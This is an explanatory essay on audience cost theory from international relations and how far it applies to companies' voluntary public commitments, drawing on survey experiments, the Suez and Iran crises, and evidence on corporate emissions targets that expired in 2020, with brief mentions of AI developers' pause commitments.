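# Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public Corporate Commitments

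## What audience costs are and how they could bind a company

An audience cost is the loss a leader or firm suffers for breaking a public commitment, beyond what it would have lost by never making one. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how governments make threats of war believable. A president who publicly warns an invader and then does nothing may look weak or dishonest at home, and an invader who knows this has more reason to take the warning seriously. Companies also make public commitments, most of them voluntary, on carbon emissions, hiring and the safety of artificial intelligence. A similar penalty might hold companies to them.

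A promise is easy to make, but keeping it can become expensive when circumstances change. The promiser then compares that expense with the consequences of breaking the promise. If those consequences are slight, the promise was cheap talk, a statement that can be made and abandoned without penalty. Listeners can anticipate this, so when a promise may become expensive to keep, they have good reason to believe it only if breaking it would be worse for the promiser than keeping it.

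### Schelling on binding oneself

The classic treatment of this problem is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, since "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, though he had not read the book itself.

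In the 1956 essay's example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves nothing, because the seller knows the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth. The buyer therefore really won't go above $16,000, and the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

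Schelling pointed out that such a device can fail, because the seller might find the third person and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Most people have no such bet available, so they usually pledge their reputation instead. That works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final outcome. It also works badly when the wording is loose. Schelling's example is a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", because nobody can later show that it did not. Anyone who wants to retreat will look for a reading of the original commitment that allows it, and a loophole that others can see in advance weakens the commitment from the start.

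Schelling noted that a corporation's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to a company they could not take to court. An ordinary voluntary pledge on a company's website lacks that legal backing. It rests only on the company's reputation, so its credibility depends on who is watching.

### Fearon's model of a crisis

The political scientist James Fearon formally modeled the reputational pledge in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which treats a crisis as a war of attrition between two states. Özyurt's *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (2014) restates the game in a form that is easy to follow with numbers.

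Two states are in a public dispute over a prize. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means waiting. If either attacks, they go to war and each bears a cost, w. If one backs down, it bears an audience cost and the other takes the prize. The audience cost starts at zero and grows as the confrontation goes on. In the simplest version it grows at a steady rate, k, so after t weeks it equals k × t.

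Each state therefore has a point of no return. Once k × t is larger than w, the state will not back down, because backing down would be worse than fighting. Suppose the cost of war, w, is 10 for each state. State A has an attentive public and its audience cost grows by 2 a week, so A passes its point of no return after five weeks. State B's audience cost grows by only 1 a week, so B would need ten. If both states know all this, B can see that A will be committed to fight by week five and that waiting until then would only increase B's own audience cost, so B gives way on the first day. A gets the prize without fighting because its public would have punished it for retreating.

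Real governments know less than that, and in Fearon's full model each state knows its own cost of war but can only guess at the other's. The audience cost of backing down rises every week. This puts pressure on a government that is bluffing and unwilling to fight, but not on one that is ready to fight, because it does not expect to back down. Bluffers therefore tend to drop out early, and each further week in the crisis is some evidence of willingness to fight. The two sides learn each other's intentions this way when neither can trust what the other says.

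*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011), a critical study of the theory, separates two effects that Fearon attributed to audience costs. A leader's willingness to risk them signals resolve that already exists. But they can also create resolve, by giving a leader who did not care enough to fight a new reason to do so. This second effect is dangerous if both sides lock themselves in before either has learned enough about the other, because then neither can retreat. It is also the more interesting effect for a company's promise, since a promise that only reveals existing good intentions does nothing to hold the company to it once those intentions change.

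A stronger audience does not guarantee success, however. Özyurt altered the model so that some leaders are stubborn and never quit, while the rest may imitate them. A bluffer who waits a little longer adds to its audience cost at rate k, but the rival might give up in the meantime, which would win the bluffer the prize (worth v) and erase the audience cost built up so far. The risk and the potential gain balance when the rival quits at a rate of k / (v + k × t), where t is the time already waited. With a prize worth 8 and the growth rates above, B must start out quitting at a rate of 2/8, or 25% a week, to keep A willing to wait, while A must start at only 1/8, or 12.5%. A bluffing B is therefore more likely to leave early, so a B that is still there after a month looks more convincingly stubborn than A does. When people already suspect that leaders are stubborn, or when the prize is small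 relative to the cost of war, this reputation can be a bigger advantage than A's attentive public.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A public threat is one of two ways to send a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called it tying hands, which makes a promise credible by raising the later cost of breaking it. The other way is sinking costs, which means taking on a cost now that cannot be recovered, as a government does when it spends money on mobilising troops. A company ties its hands when its chief executive publicly announces a dated target, and sinks costs when it pays for a cleaner factory.

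Money already spent shows that the firm was serious when it spent it, but if circumstances change, it gives the firm no reason to continue, because the money is gone either way. A new factory is a mixed case, as it may also make the promise cheaper to keep. By contrast, a firm that ties its hands loses nothing unless it backs out, and the loss is then meant to be painful.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to this pair. A signaller incurs sunk costs up front whether or not it keeps its promise, and tied-hands costs later, only if it reneges. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, also come later, but the signaller incurs them regardless. Reducible costs come up front, but the signaller can recover them by keeping the promise, much like a deposit. In Quek's experiments, small sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs made a signal no more credible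 than a free one, and only large ones helped. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. For a company, this suggests that a mild risk of embarrassment may not make a promise any more believable, while a modest sum held by an outsider until the firm delivers might.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these terms to AI policy in a 2023 brief. It listed public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as a form of tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as a form of sunk cost.

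Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands on questions of war because being dragged into the wrong war would be too damaging. They write flexible language into their alliance treaties and prefer sinking costs to tying their hands. Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war and expects actors elsewhere to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. A company would presumably do the same, so its lawyers will often prefer "we aim to" to "we will".

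### What an audience needs

Fearon expected democracies to generate higher audience costs than autocracies, since voters can remove a leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in 2008 work on autocracies that Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, calls path-breaking, asked what an audience must have before a threat gains anything from it, and the answer does not mention elections. Weeks set three conditions:

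1. Some group has the means and the incentive to act together to punish the leader.
2. That group thinks backing down after a commitment is worse than never having made the commitment.
3. Outsiders can see that the leader is exposed to such punishment.

Acting together is hard because someone who moves against a leader alone usually fails and may suffer for it, so each person waits for a sign that enough others will move. A dictator who controls the secret police can stop such signs from spreading. But a small group of insiders with secure positions can coordinate, as the Soviet leadership did when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. This makes the theory easier to apply to companies, which hold no general elections but do have insiders, and outsiders with money at stake.

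### A firm's audiences

A government that makes a threat in a crisis has two audiences, the foreign opponent who must believe the threat and the public at home who would punish a bluff. For a company, these audiences often overlap. An official who holds back a new rule because an industry has promised to behave is relying on that promise, and can punish the industry for breaking it by reviving the rule.

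| Audience | What it can do to a firm that breaks a promise |
|---|---|
| Customers | Buy elsewhere, or boycott |
| Staff and recruits | Leave, protest, refuse to join |
| Investors | Sell shares, vote against directors, file resolutions |
| Suppliers and business partners | End contracts or demand stricter terms |
| Campaigners and journalists | Notice the breach and tell everyone else |
| Officials and courts | Investigate, regulate, hear lawsuits where the promise has legal force |

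Customers are the largest of these groups but, on the available evidence, a weak one. Christensen, De George and colleagues (2023) matched weekly sales of American brands with public revelations of corporate irresponsibility. Sales did not change after the vast majority of these revelations, but a small number of highly visible ones cut a brand's weekly sales by 5.8% over the following four weeks. The accounting scholar Danye Wang studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*, Wang found that consumers' efforts to change companies rarely succeed, and that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. These studies cover misconduct in general, and a broken pledge often attracts less attention.

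*On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where Their Mouths Are* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising work by Christensen and colleagues, suggests that potential employees and supply-chain partners may also impose longer-term costs, and that accused firms may respond with new social responsibility commitments. If so, some corporate promises are reactions to earlier penalties.

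The closest corporate parallel to an audience cost comes from the stock market. The management scholars Connelly and Trudell used text analysis to measure how far companies had portrayed themselves as virtuous. When a company was caught doing something unethical, investors punished it much more if it had a record of such talk. The earlier statements raised the cost of the later conduct, as the theory requires. But general talk of virtue is less specific than a promise with a deadline, and a penalty for hypocritical wrongdoing does not show that investors mind when a firm drops a target that was costing them money.

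### When a firm keeps its promise

Tomz offers a simpler model than Fearon's. One leader challenges another, who can concede or resist. If the other resists, the challenger must fight or back down, and backing down has a domestic price. The challenge is credible when that price is worse than the war. (Tomz's survey experiments suggest that voters do disapprove of empty threats.)

The same comparison works for a company, with one addition. A military crisis happens in full view, while a company's breach may pass unseen. Let c be the cost of keeping the promise, a the penalty if people notice a breach, and p the chance that they notice. A firm that looks only at its own expected losses keeps its promise when

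**p × a > c**

The term a includes only the part of the penalty that comes from having promised. If some customers would have avoided the firm over its conduct even without a promise, losing them is already a reason to behave well, and it reduces c.

A hypothetical furniture maker promises to use only timber from certified forests by 2030, which will cost an extra $10 million. If a breach came to light, the firm would lose $20 million in orders from retailers, $12 million from staff departures and $8 million in its dealings with officials, so the audience cost, a, is $40 million. The chance of discovery is one in two, so the expected penalty is $20 million. That is more than the $10 million the firm would save by breaking its promise, so it keeps its word.

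Then the price of certified timber jumps and c rises to $30 million. The expected penalty is still $20 million, so the firm now does better to break the promise. An outside auditor who publishes the results could make the promise worth keeping again. If p rises to 0.9, the expected penalty becomes $36 million. Vague wording lowers p. Had the firm said that it "aims to favour" certified timber, the chance of anyone establishing a breach might be 0.2 and the expected penalty $8 million, which would be too small to make the firm keep the promise even at the original price.

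Visibility also stops helping once c exceeds the whole penalty. If c reaches $45 million, the firm will break its promise even if everyone is watching, and only a larger a could prevent that. A contract under which the firm owes a retailer another $20 million for missing the date would raise a to $60 million, and the expected penalty with the auditor in place would be $54 million. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to believe the furniture maker should therefore ask how expensive the promise could plausibly become, and whether the penalty would still be larger then.

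### Where the comparison is weak

A company has no voters. Customers and staff can hurt it by leaving, but they can rarely dismiss the chief executive. In Fearon's model the person who decides to back down also bears the loss, whereas in a company a few managers decide and most of the loss falls on the firm. The value of a that matters to a chief executive may therefore be a small fraction of the $40 million above. A manager who announces a target for 2030 may also have left by then.

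A company's audiences also want different things. Voters may disagree about a war, but the theory assumes that most of them dislike a bluff. A firm's shareholders may welcome the end of an expensive promise, and some customers may have disliked it from the beginning. Suppose that dropping the timber pledge brings the furniture maker $15 million of business from people who thought it was silly. The net penalty falls to $25 million, and the expected penalty, even with the auditor, falls to $22.5 million. The company would now break the promise if keeping it cost $30 million, whereas before it would have kept it. For some pledges the net penalty could be below zero, in which case Weeks's second condition fails and more publicity would not help.

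A company's promise probably also weakens over time. Fearon's audience costs rise because the two sides remain in a confrontation that everyone is following. A corporate pledge usually gets most of its attention on the day it is announced, and no opponent presses the company to keep it afterwards. By the deadline, the company may be the only party that remembers the exact wording. Many of the corporate emissions targets that expired in 2020 were missed or abandoned, and hardly anyone noticed.

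The board is the body that can dismiss a chief executive. Of all a firm's audiences, it most resembles the Soviet insiders of 1964, because it is small, it meets regularly, and its members can talk to each other without much fear. But the directors have often approved the promise and may be asked to approve abandoning it. They also generally answer to shareholders, who may have the most to gain from letting it lapse.

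## Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

In surveys, audiences punish leaders who back down. Researchers have had much more trouble finding this punishment in real crises. Survey results also conflict on how audiences respond to the kind of reversal most like a company breaking a promise of restraint.

### Tomz's experiment

When a real leader bluffs and then loses support, the public may have disliked the whole policy rather than the bluff. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz avoided this problem by inventing a crisis and varying only the president's response. American respondents read that a country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. Everyone then rated how the president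 had handled the situation.

Both stories end with the invasion under way and no American troops in it, so a gap between the two groups' ratings must come from the threat. The empty threat lowered the president's rating by 16 percentage points. Tomz also tested versions in which the president displayed forces or used them in a limited way before backing down, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation. Of the respondents who disapproved of the empty threat, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

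The result does not seem limited to Americans. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) ran an audience cost experiment and three other well-known foreign policy experiments in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, and found that the original results generally held.

Still, survey respondents can disapprove of an imaginary president without giving anything up. Snyder and Borghard also doubt that news coverage would make a broken threat as prominent as a survey does. Both problems are probably worse for companies, because their broken promises get less attention and punishing them means shopping elsewhere. The 16 points measure what people think of an empty threat after being told about it, not what they would do in response.

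### What respondents dislike

The president who made the empty threat both threatened war and went back on the threat, while the president who stayed out did neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that respondents might be punishing either act. They call the penalty for threatening force a belligerence cost and the penalty for breaking one's word an inconsistency cost.

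To separate disapproval of the threat from disapproval of backing down, an experiment needs a third story, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. The difference in approval between staying out and carrying out the threat is the penalty for belligerence, and the difference between carrying it out and backing down is the penalty for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual two-story experiment may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are. A company's pledge can have a similar problem, since some customers may dislike the firm for having made it at all.

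A president who threatens and then retreats may also seem incompetent for misjudging the situation. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) argue that earlier surveys mixed this impression with inconsistency. Tomz's figures suggest that perceived incompetence explains only part of the result. When Tomz left out the respondents who thought the president incompetent for misreading the crisis, the share objecting to inconsistency fell from 72% to 61%.

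*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports a placebo test in which some respondents read the standard crisis story and others read a comparable story with a different setting. Respondents disliked inconsistent politicians whatever the subject. This is an objection to a theory about a nation's reputation abroad, because the standard experiment might be picking up a general distaste for people who contradict themselves. It is also mildly encouraging for applying the findings to companies, since a general distaste is more likely to extend to chief executives.

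The evidence that audiences punish broken commitments is weaker in trade policy, which is closer to business than war is. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or policies?*, tested how people reacted when a leader's trade decision broke an international agreement. Respondents who already had a view on free trade, for or against, reacted only weakly to the breach, while those without strong views reacted much more. If companies' audiences behave the same way, the people most likely to mind a broken promise for its own sake are the least likely to be following the issue. Investors and campaigners, who do follow it, mostly already have firm opinions about the policy.

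### Backing out and backing in

Tomz's president threatens to act and then doesn't, but a leader can also promise restraint and then act. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address, in 1861, that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and by the end of June he had authorised an offensive in Virginia. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, call the first kind of reversal backing out and the second backing in. They reasoned that people who dislike broken commitments as such should punish both.

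They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and used Tomz's invasion story with six different endings. The table gives the share of respondents who approved of the president in each.

| What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% | n/a |
| Threatened to go in, then stayed out (backing out) | 29% | 65% |
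| Threatened to go in, and went in | 53% | n/a |
| Promised to stay out, then went in (backing in) | 41% | 51% |

The fair comparisons are between presidents who took the same final action. Among those who kept troops at home, making an empty threat lowered approval by 22 points. Among those who sent troops, breaking a promise of restraint lowered it by 12. The figures also give a rough check on the belligerence cost. Presidents who threatened force and used it were about as popular as those who stayed out without threatening it, so the threat alone did little damage on average, although opposite reactions from hawks and doves may have cancelled out.

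Levy and colleagues also asked whether other countries would believe the president in future. Backing out and backing in each raised the share of respondents who doubted it by more than 30 points. Backing out also raised the share who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, but backing in, which breaks a promise of restraint, raised it by only 8. For a company, losing credibility with little loss of perceived competence would hurt only if it needed people to believe another promise.

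People may be more lenient about backing in partly because they assume the president had a good reason. Respondents who read about a president backing in were 8 points more likely to believe that the president had acted on new information, though nobody had told them so. The wording may matter too. The threat had a stated trigger, "if the attack continued", which made a breach easy to see. The promise to stay out had no stated conditions, and some respondents may have understood it as a promise to stay out for now.

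Takei and Paolino, in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out, but none for backing in. Respondents approved of a president who promised to stay out and then went in about as much as one who had been consistent. Takei and Paolino suggest that the penalty may depend on the period or the context. Quek found a penalty for breaking a commitment to peace in a 2017 experiment with a similar design, so the replication doesn't settle whether audiences punish backing in.

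The difference between backing out and backing in matters for many corporate promises about dangerous products. A firm that misses an emissions target has failed to do something it said it would do, which is like backing out. An AI developer that trains a kind of model it promised not to train is backing in. One experiment found that the penalty for backing in was about half as large as the penalty for backing out, and another found no penalty for backing in.

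Unlike the promise in these experiments, a pause commitment normally states the conditions under which the developer will stop, so it has an explicit trigger, as a threat does. If Levy and colleagues are right that a clear trigger makes inconsistency easier to punish, audiences might punish a developer more for breaking a carefully written pause commitment than the 12 points in their study imply. A developer that wrote "we have no current plans to train such a model" would give up that advantage. None of these studies compared different wordings, although Levy and colleagues proposed doing so.

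### Giving a reason

The results in the right-hand column of the table do not fit the theory well. In those versions, the president cited new information about American interests to explain the change of course, and military experts agreed. Approval of the president who backed out rose to 65%, 14 points higher than for the president who had never made a threat. Approval of the president who backed in recovered to 51%, statistically indistinguishable from approval of the president who had threatened war and gone through with it.

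In a 2012 survey by Levendusky and Horowitz, 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, against 33% for one who stayed out from the start, though that difference was not statistically significant. In a smaller follow-up to their own study, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and either one reduced the penalty for backing down.

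Snyder and Borghard point out that such explanations should not impress people who care mainly about consistency, because those people would think the leader should not have made a flat commitment in a situation that could change. Instead, respondents seem to have been relieved that the president was not going ahead with a bad idea.

The surveys probably make excuses look more effective than they are. Respondents read that the president had new information and that experts agreed, and nobody in the story disputed it. A real president has opponents who will dispute the excuse. A company may be in a better position than a president to defend an excuse, because it often controls the facts it cites, and outsiders can't easily check its costs or internal test results.

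The most serious problem for a company's promise is that whatever makes it expensive to keep also tends to make breaking it more forgivable. The furniture maker in the earlier example wanted to abandon its timber pledge because the price of certified timber had jumped, which is also an excellent excuse. With an auditor in place, the firm expected a $36 million penalty for breaking the pledge, so it still paid the $30 million that keeping it now cost. If the excuse persuades enough people to cut the expected penalty by a quarter, to $27 million, the firm breaks its promise. AI developers can use the same kind of argument, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it cited changed circumstances in removing its pause commitment.

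### Suez and Tehran

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats that could produce them. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". When they wanted to retreat, they could argue that the opponent's action was not the type they had warned about, or that some lesser step had already carried out the threat.

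Leaders do sometimes issue clear ultimatums, as Britain and France did in the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal. At the end of October the two countries demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to intervene in whatever strength was needed. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but within days they accepted a ceasefire under financial pressure from the United States, a very public failure to carry out their threat.

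British voters did not seem to mind when the prime minister, Anthony Eden, backed down over Suez in 1956. In September, 49% had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had favoured it. In mid-November, after the ceasefire, 53% approved of Eden's handling of the situation, a little below the 59% who had approved in August. In December, 53% thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34% thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, although some hawkish members of his party may have encouraged him to go, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. His opponents attacked him for making the ultimatum and for lying to Parliament about Israel's part in the plan, but hardly anyone complained that he had failed to finish the operation.

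Jimmy Carter suffered politically during the Iran hostage crisis, which began when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. But the order of events doesn't fit audience cost theory, because voters wanted a tougher policy before he promised one. By January 1980, 58% of Americans already thought Carter should have taken stronger action. He threatened military force in April and later failed to follow through.

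Snyder and Borghard could not find a convincing case of audience costs, in which the public opposed using force but still punished the leader for not carrying out a threat to use it. People forgave the broken threat when they agreed with the retreat, and those who were angry had usually wanted force all along.

Their study is a limited guide to companies because it covered only threats made during a crisis and excluded promises and commitments made long before one began. A corporate pledge is usually both a promise and a long-term commitment. But it is not obvious why people would punish a company for breaking such a pledge more severely than they punished Eden.

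### Missing cases

The historical argument faces a selection problem, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz set out in 2001. Leaders won't make an empty threat if they know it would ruin them, so the larger the audience cost, the less often anyone will see a leader incur it. We should therefore expect few recorded cases of punishment whether audience costs are tiny or enormous.

The same problem affects the evidence on companies. Suppose ten firms each make a promise that turns out to cost $30 million to keep. Breaking it would cost four of the firms $50 million each in lost business and the other six only $10 million each, so the four keep their promises and the six break theirs. Someone who studies only the broken promises will find an average penalty of $10 million, when the average across all ten firms is $26 million. Firms that expected an even larger penalty may have made a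 vague promise or none at all.

Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think the reply goes too far. A threat gains credibility from an audience only if the leader runs some risk of punishment. Leaders sometimes take that risk and fail, as Eden did, and what happens to them is evidence of whether audiences punish. Companies break public promises far more often than governments abandon ultimatums, so there are more cases to observe. A light penalty in one case shows that the promise was not binding. It reveals less about the promises firms kept, since they may have kept some to avoid a heavy penalty and others because keeping them cost little.

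Researchers can get around this problem by inferring the size of the penalty from what governments do, including what they avoid. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) built a model in which two countries choose each month between peace, a crisis and war, taking into account how the other will respond later. A country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent does not. They then estimated the costs that best explain monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007.

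Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco treated each country's relations with each opponent separately and found that higher audience costs led the country to start more disputes in 81% of cases. A government that cannot easily retreat has more reason to start a dispute because its threats are more credible. In 75% of cases, a rise in one country's audience costs made its opponent concede more often. The same credibility discourages other countries from starting disputes with it, and this effect was stronger overall. They conclude that higher audience costs in every country would make the world more peaceful.

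Their estimates also suggest that a free press can raise audience costs considerably, which fits the idea that people can punish a breach only if they know about it. But the estimates include any loss from backing down first, even losses unrelated to a broken promise, so they can't measure how much people care about consistency. For business, the finding about disputes suggests that a firm with a strict audience might use public commitments more aggressively. It could vow to match any competitor's price, for instance, and expect competitors to believe it.

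### What the other side expects

An audience cost makes a threat credible only if the opponent knows about it. Snyder and Borghard doubt that opponents, particularly authoritarian ones, consider these costs. Nasser paid attention to British public opinion during the Suez crisis, but the film that impressed him, of a huge antiwar rally in London, made Eden's threat less believable.

Until recently, nobody had used the usual kind of survey to test whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's public to disapprove of a leader who backs down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country wants the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring state. In some versions, the country's leader threatens to remove the base by force. The United States stays, and the leader does nothing.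 Respondents then judged whether the people of that country would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

Respondents expected an empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 28.6 points. Making the threat also worked as a signal, raising the share of respondents who thought an attack likely by more than 20 points. The expected penalty did not differ significantly between democracies (27 points) and dictatorships (30 points). This suggests that outsiders do not need to see an election to expect a punishment, which is useful for applying the theory to companies, since they have no voters either.

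Takei and colleagues surveyed ordinary citizens, and officials who deal with real threats may think differently. The respondents in both their study and Tomz's were also told directly about the empty threat. The two experiments used different scenarios, so their numbers are only roughly comparable, but Americans expected a foreign public to impose a larger penalty than the 16 or 22 points that Americans imposed on their own president. If people tend to overestimate the penalty, they may believe promises more than they should. An official who holds back a regulation because they are sure the public would punish a company for breaking its word may be relying on a punishment that won't happen.

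## Corporate emissions targets that expired in 2020

The surveys used hypothetical presidents, but companies break enough real promises for researchers to look for the punishment directly. At the end of 2020, more than a thousand companies worldwide reached deadlines they had set themselves for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traces what happened to these targets and whether anyone penalised the companies that missed them.

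Of the 1,041 firms, 633 met their targets, 88 failed and 320 stopped reporting on them without giving a final result. Together the firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2020, around 5% of the world total. The researchers found almost no sign that the 88 suffered for failing.

### Met, missed and vanished

The data came from CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies each year about their emissions and targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

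They then sorted the targets by each firm's last report to CDP. A target counted as met if the firm reported full progress or marked it as achieved. It counted as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in the 2021 survey, which covered 2020, and had fallen short. It counted as disappeared if the firm's last report on it came earlier and showed it unfinished, as when a company set a target in 2016, reported progress for two years and left it out from 2019 onwards. The sample excluded firms that had left the survey altogether.

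This method probably overstates how well the companies did. The results are self-reported, although firms that reported failure had cut their emissions less than those that reported success. A firm with several targets could also meet one, let another disappear and still count as a success.

Some firms had replaced their vanished targets with tougher ones that had later dates, so not every vanished target was a missed one. The researchers compared the vanished targets that specified an absolute cut with the firms' actual emissions in 2020 and found that about 63% of those firms would have missed. If the same share held for all 320, there would be about 200 hidden failures on top of the 88 open ones, and about 28% of all the firms would have fallen short. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

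Firms still drop emissions targets quietly. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* describes a handful of American companies that recently revised or removed targets, in many cases by leaving them out of their latest disclosures without explanation.

### Looking for a penalty

Jiang and colleagues first measured each firm's abnormal return, the part of a share price movement that market-wide movements do not explain, over the three days around each date when investors could have learned the outcome of its emissions target. These dates were the day CDP released its data to investors in October 2021, the day the firm published its sustainability report, and the day any news story appeared. Share prices did not react significantly around any of these dates, although investors do punish companies for missing earnings forecasts.

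They also checked the tone of environmental news about each firm, its environmental scores from two rating agencies, and, for American firms, the number of environmental shareholder proposals. They compared how each measure changed at firms that missed their targets and firms that met them, and again found no significant penalty for missing. The result held when they accounted for the pandemic, how ambitious the targets were, and whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports. The one exception was among firms that had missed an unambitious target, which received lower environmental scores from the agency MSCI.

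These tests could have missed a slow penalty. The data on news, ratings and proposals ended in 2021, only a few months after CDP released the results, and the researchers did not measure sales or staff departures. With 88 failures, the tests could also have missed a modest effect. The study is good evidence against a large, quick penalty from investors or raters, but weaker evidence about the other audiences.

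Firms had benefited when they announced the same targets. The long-term tone of their environmental news coverage improved, and so did their scores from both rating agencies. Their share prices did not react significantly, though that test covered only 90 firms. The press covered 89 firms' announcements but only 51 firms' results.

On these measures, a firm that announced a target and missed it was better off than if it had kept quiet, so its audience cost was negative. Raters and journalists took the targets seriously enough to reward firms for announcing them, but mostly did not check whether firms met them. Firms that set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if companies had noticed that few people checked.

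### How likely was anyone to notice?

| Outcome | Firms | Firms that issued a press release about it | Firms with news coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting | 320 | 0 | 0 |

The press reported three of the 88 failures, or 3.4%. This is a rough estimate of p, the chance of detection, in the rule that a firm keeps its promise when p × a > c. The furniture maker from the first section faced a $40 million penalty if people noticed it had broken its timber pledge. With a 3.4% chance of detection, its expected penalty is about $1.4 million, far below the $10 million cost of keeping the pledge. The penalty would have to be over $290 million for the firm to keep its pledge.

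News coverage is an imperfect measure of detection, because people can learn of a failure in other ways. Staff may know, and investors could look up the CDP data. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the failing firms, and 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. If everyone who mattered had read them, p would be one in three and the furniture maker's expected penalty would be $13.3 million, just enough to make it keep the pledge. The researchers also searched only headlines published up to the end of 2021, so they would have missed later stories and mentions in the body of an article.

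The figure also describes only firms that failed. Firms that expected close scrutiny may have made sure they succeeded, so p could be higher for the 633 that met their targets. Targets fared better at firms whose emissions already attracted a lot of news coverage, and in countries with a freer press. This fits the theory, although such firms and countries differ in other ways too.

A firm also has a good deal of control over p. Only 16 of the 88 firms stated plainly in their own reports that they had missed their targets. All three companies in the news were among those 16, so about one in five of the candid firms got bad press and none of the others did. Candour therefore raised the expected penalty, which gives other firms a reason to word their reports more vaguely or stop mentioning the target.

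The three companies were the food company Kraft Heinz, the delivery company FedEx and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. The headlines about Kraft Heinz and FedEx mentioned the missed targets. From the day before the story to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz had an abnormal return of −5.8% and FedEx had one of −4.2%. Both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year.

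Those falls are large, as one would expect if publicity were what had been missing, but two cases are weak evidence. If a share typically strays from the market by 1.5% a day, it would typically stray by 1.5% × √12, or about 5%, over 12 trading days without any special news, so falls of this size happen by chance fairly often. Other news about the company could also have moved the price in a window that long. Jiang and colleagues present the two falls only as case studies.

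### Pledges that predict lower emissions

Other research is much more favorable to corporate pledges. In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 44,605 environmental news articles about listed American companies from 2005 to 2023 for new, specific commitments to cut direct emissions. On the day of a pledge, the firm's share price rose by 0.14% to 0.21% more than otherwise expected, and by about 0.34% more if it was the firm's first pledge. Pledges that gave no details of how the firm would make the cuts had no significant effect.

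Emissions also fell afterwards. Five years after a first pledge, a firm's emissions were about 14% lower than those of similar firms that had made none. This is the highest of the paper's six estimates. The other five, which use different statistical methods or leave out some controls, range from 5% to 10%, and only one of them is statistically significant. All six estimates are in the same direction, so pledges probably predict lower emissions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

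Bauer and colleagues do not claim that the pledges caused the cuts. A company may have planned for years to replace its equipment and announced a target just before starting. Investors would still learn something from the announcement because they could not see the plan before.

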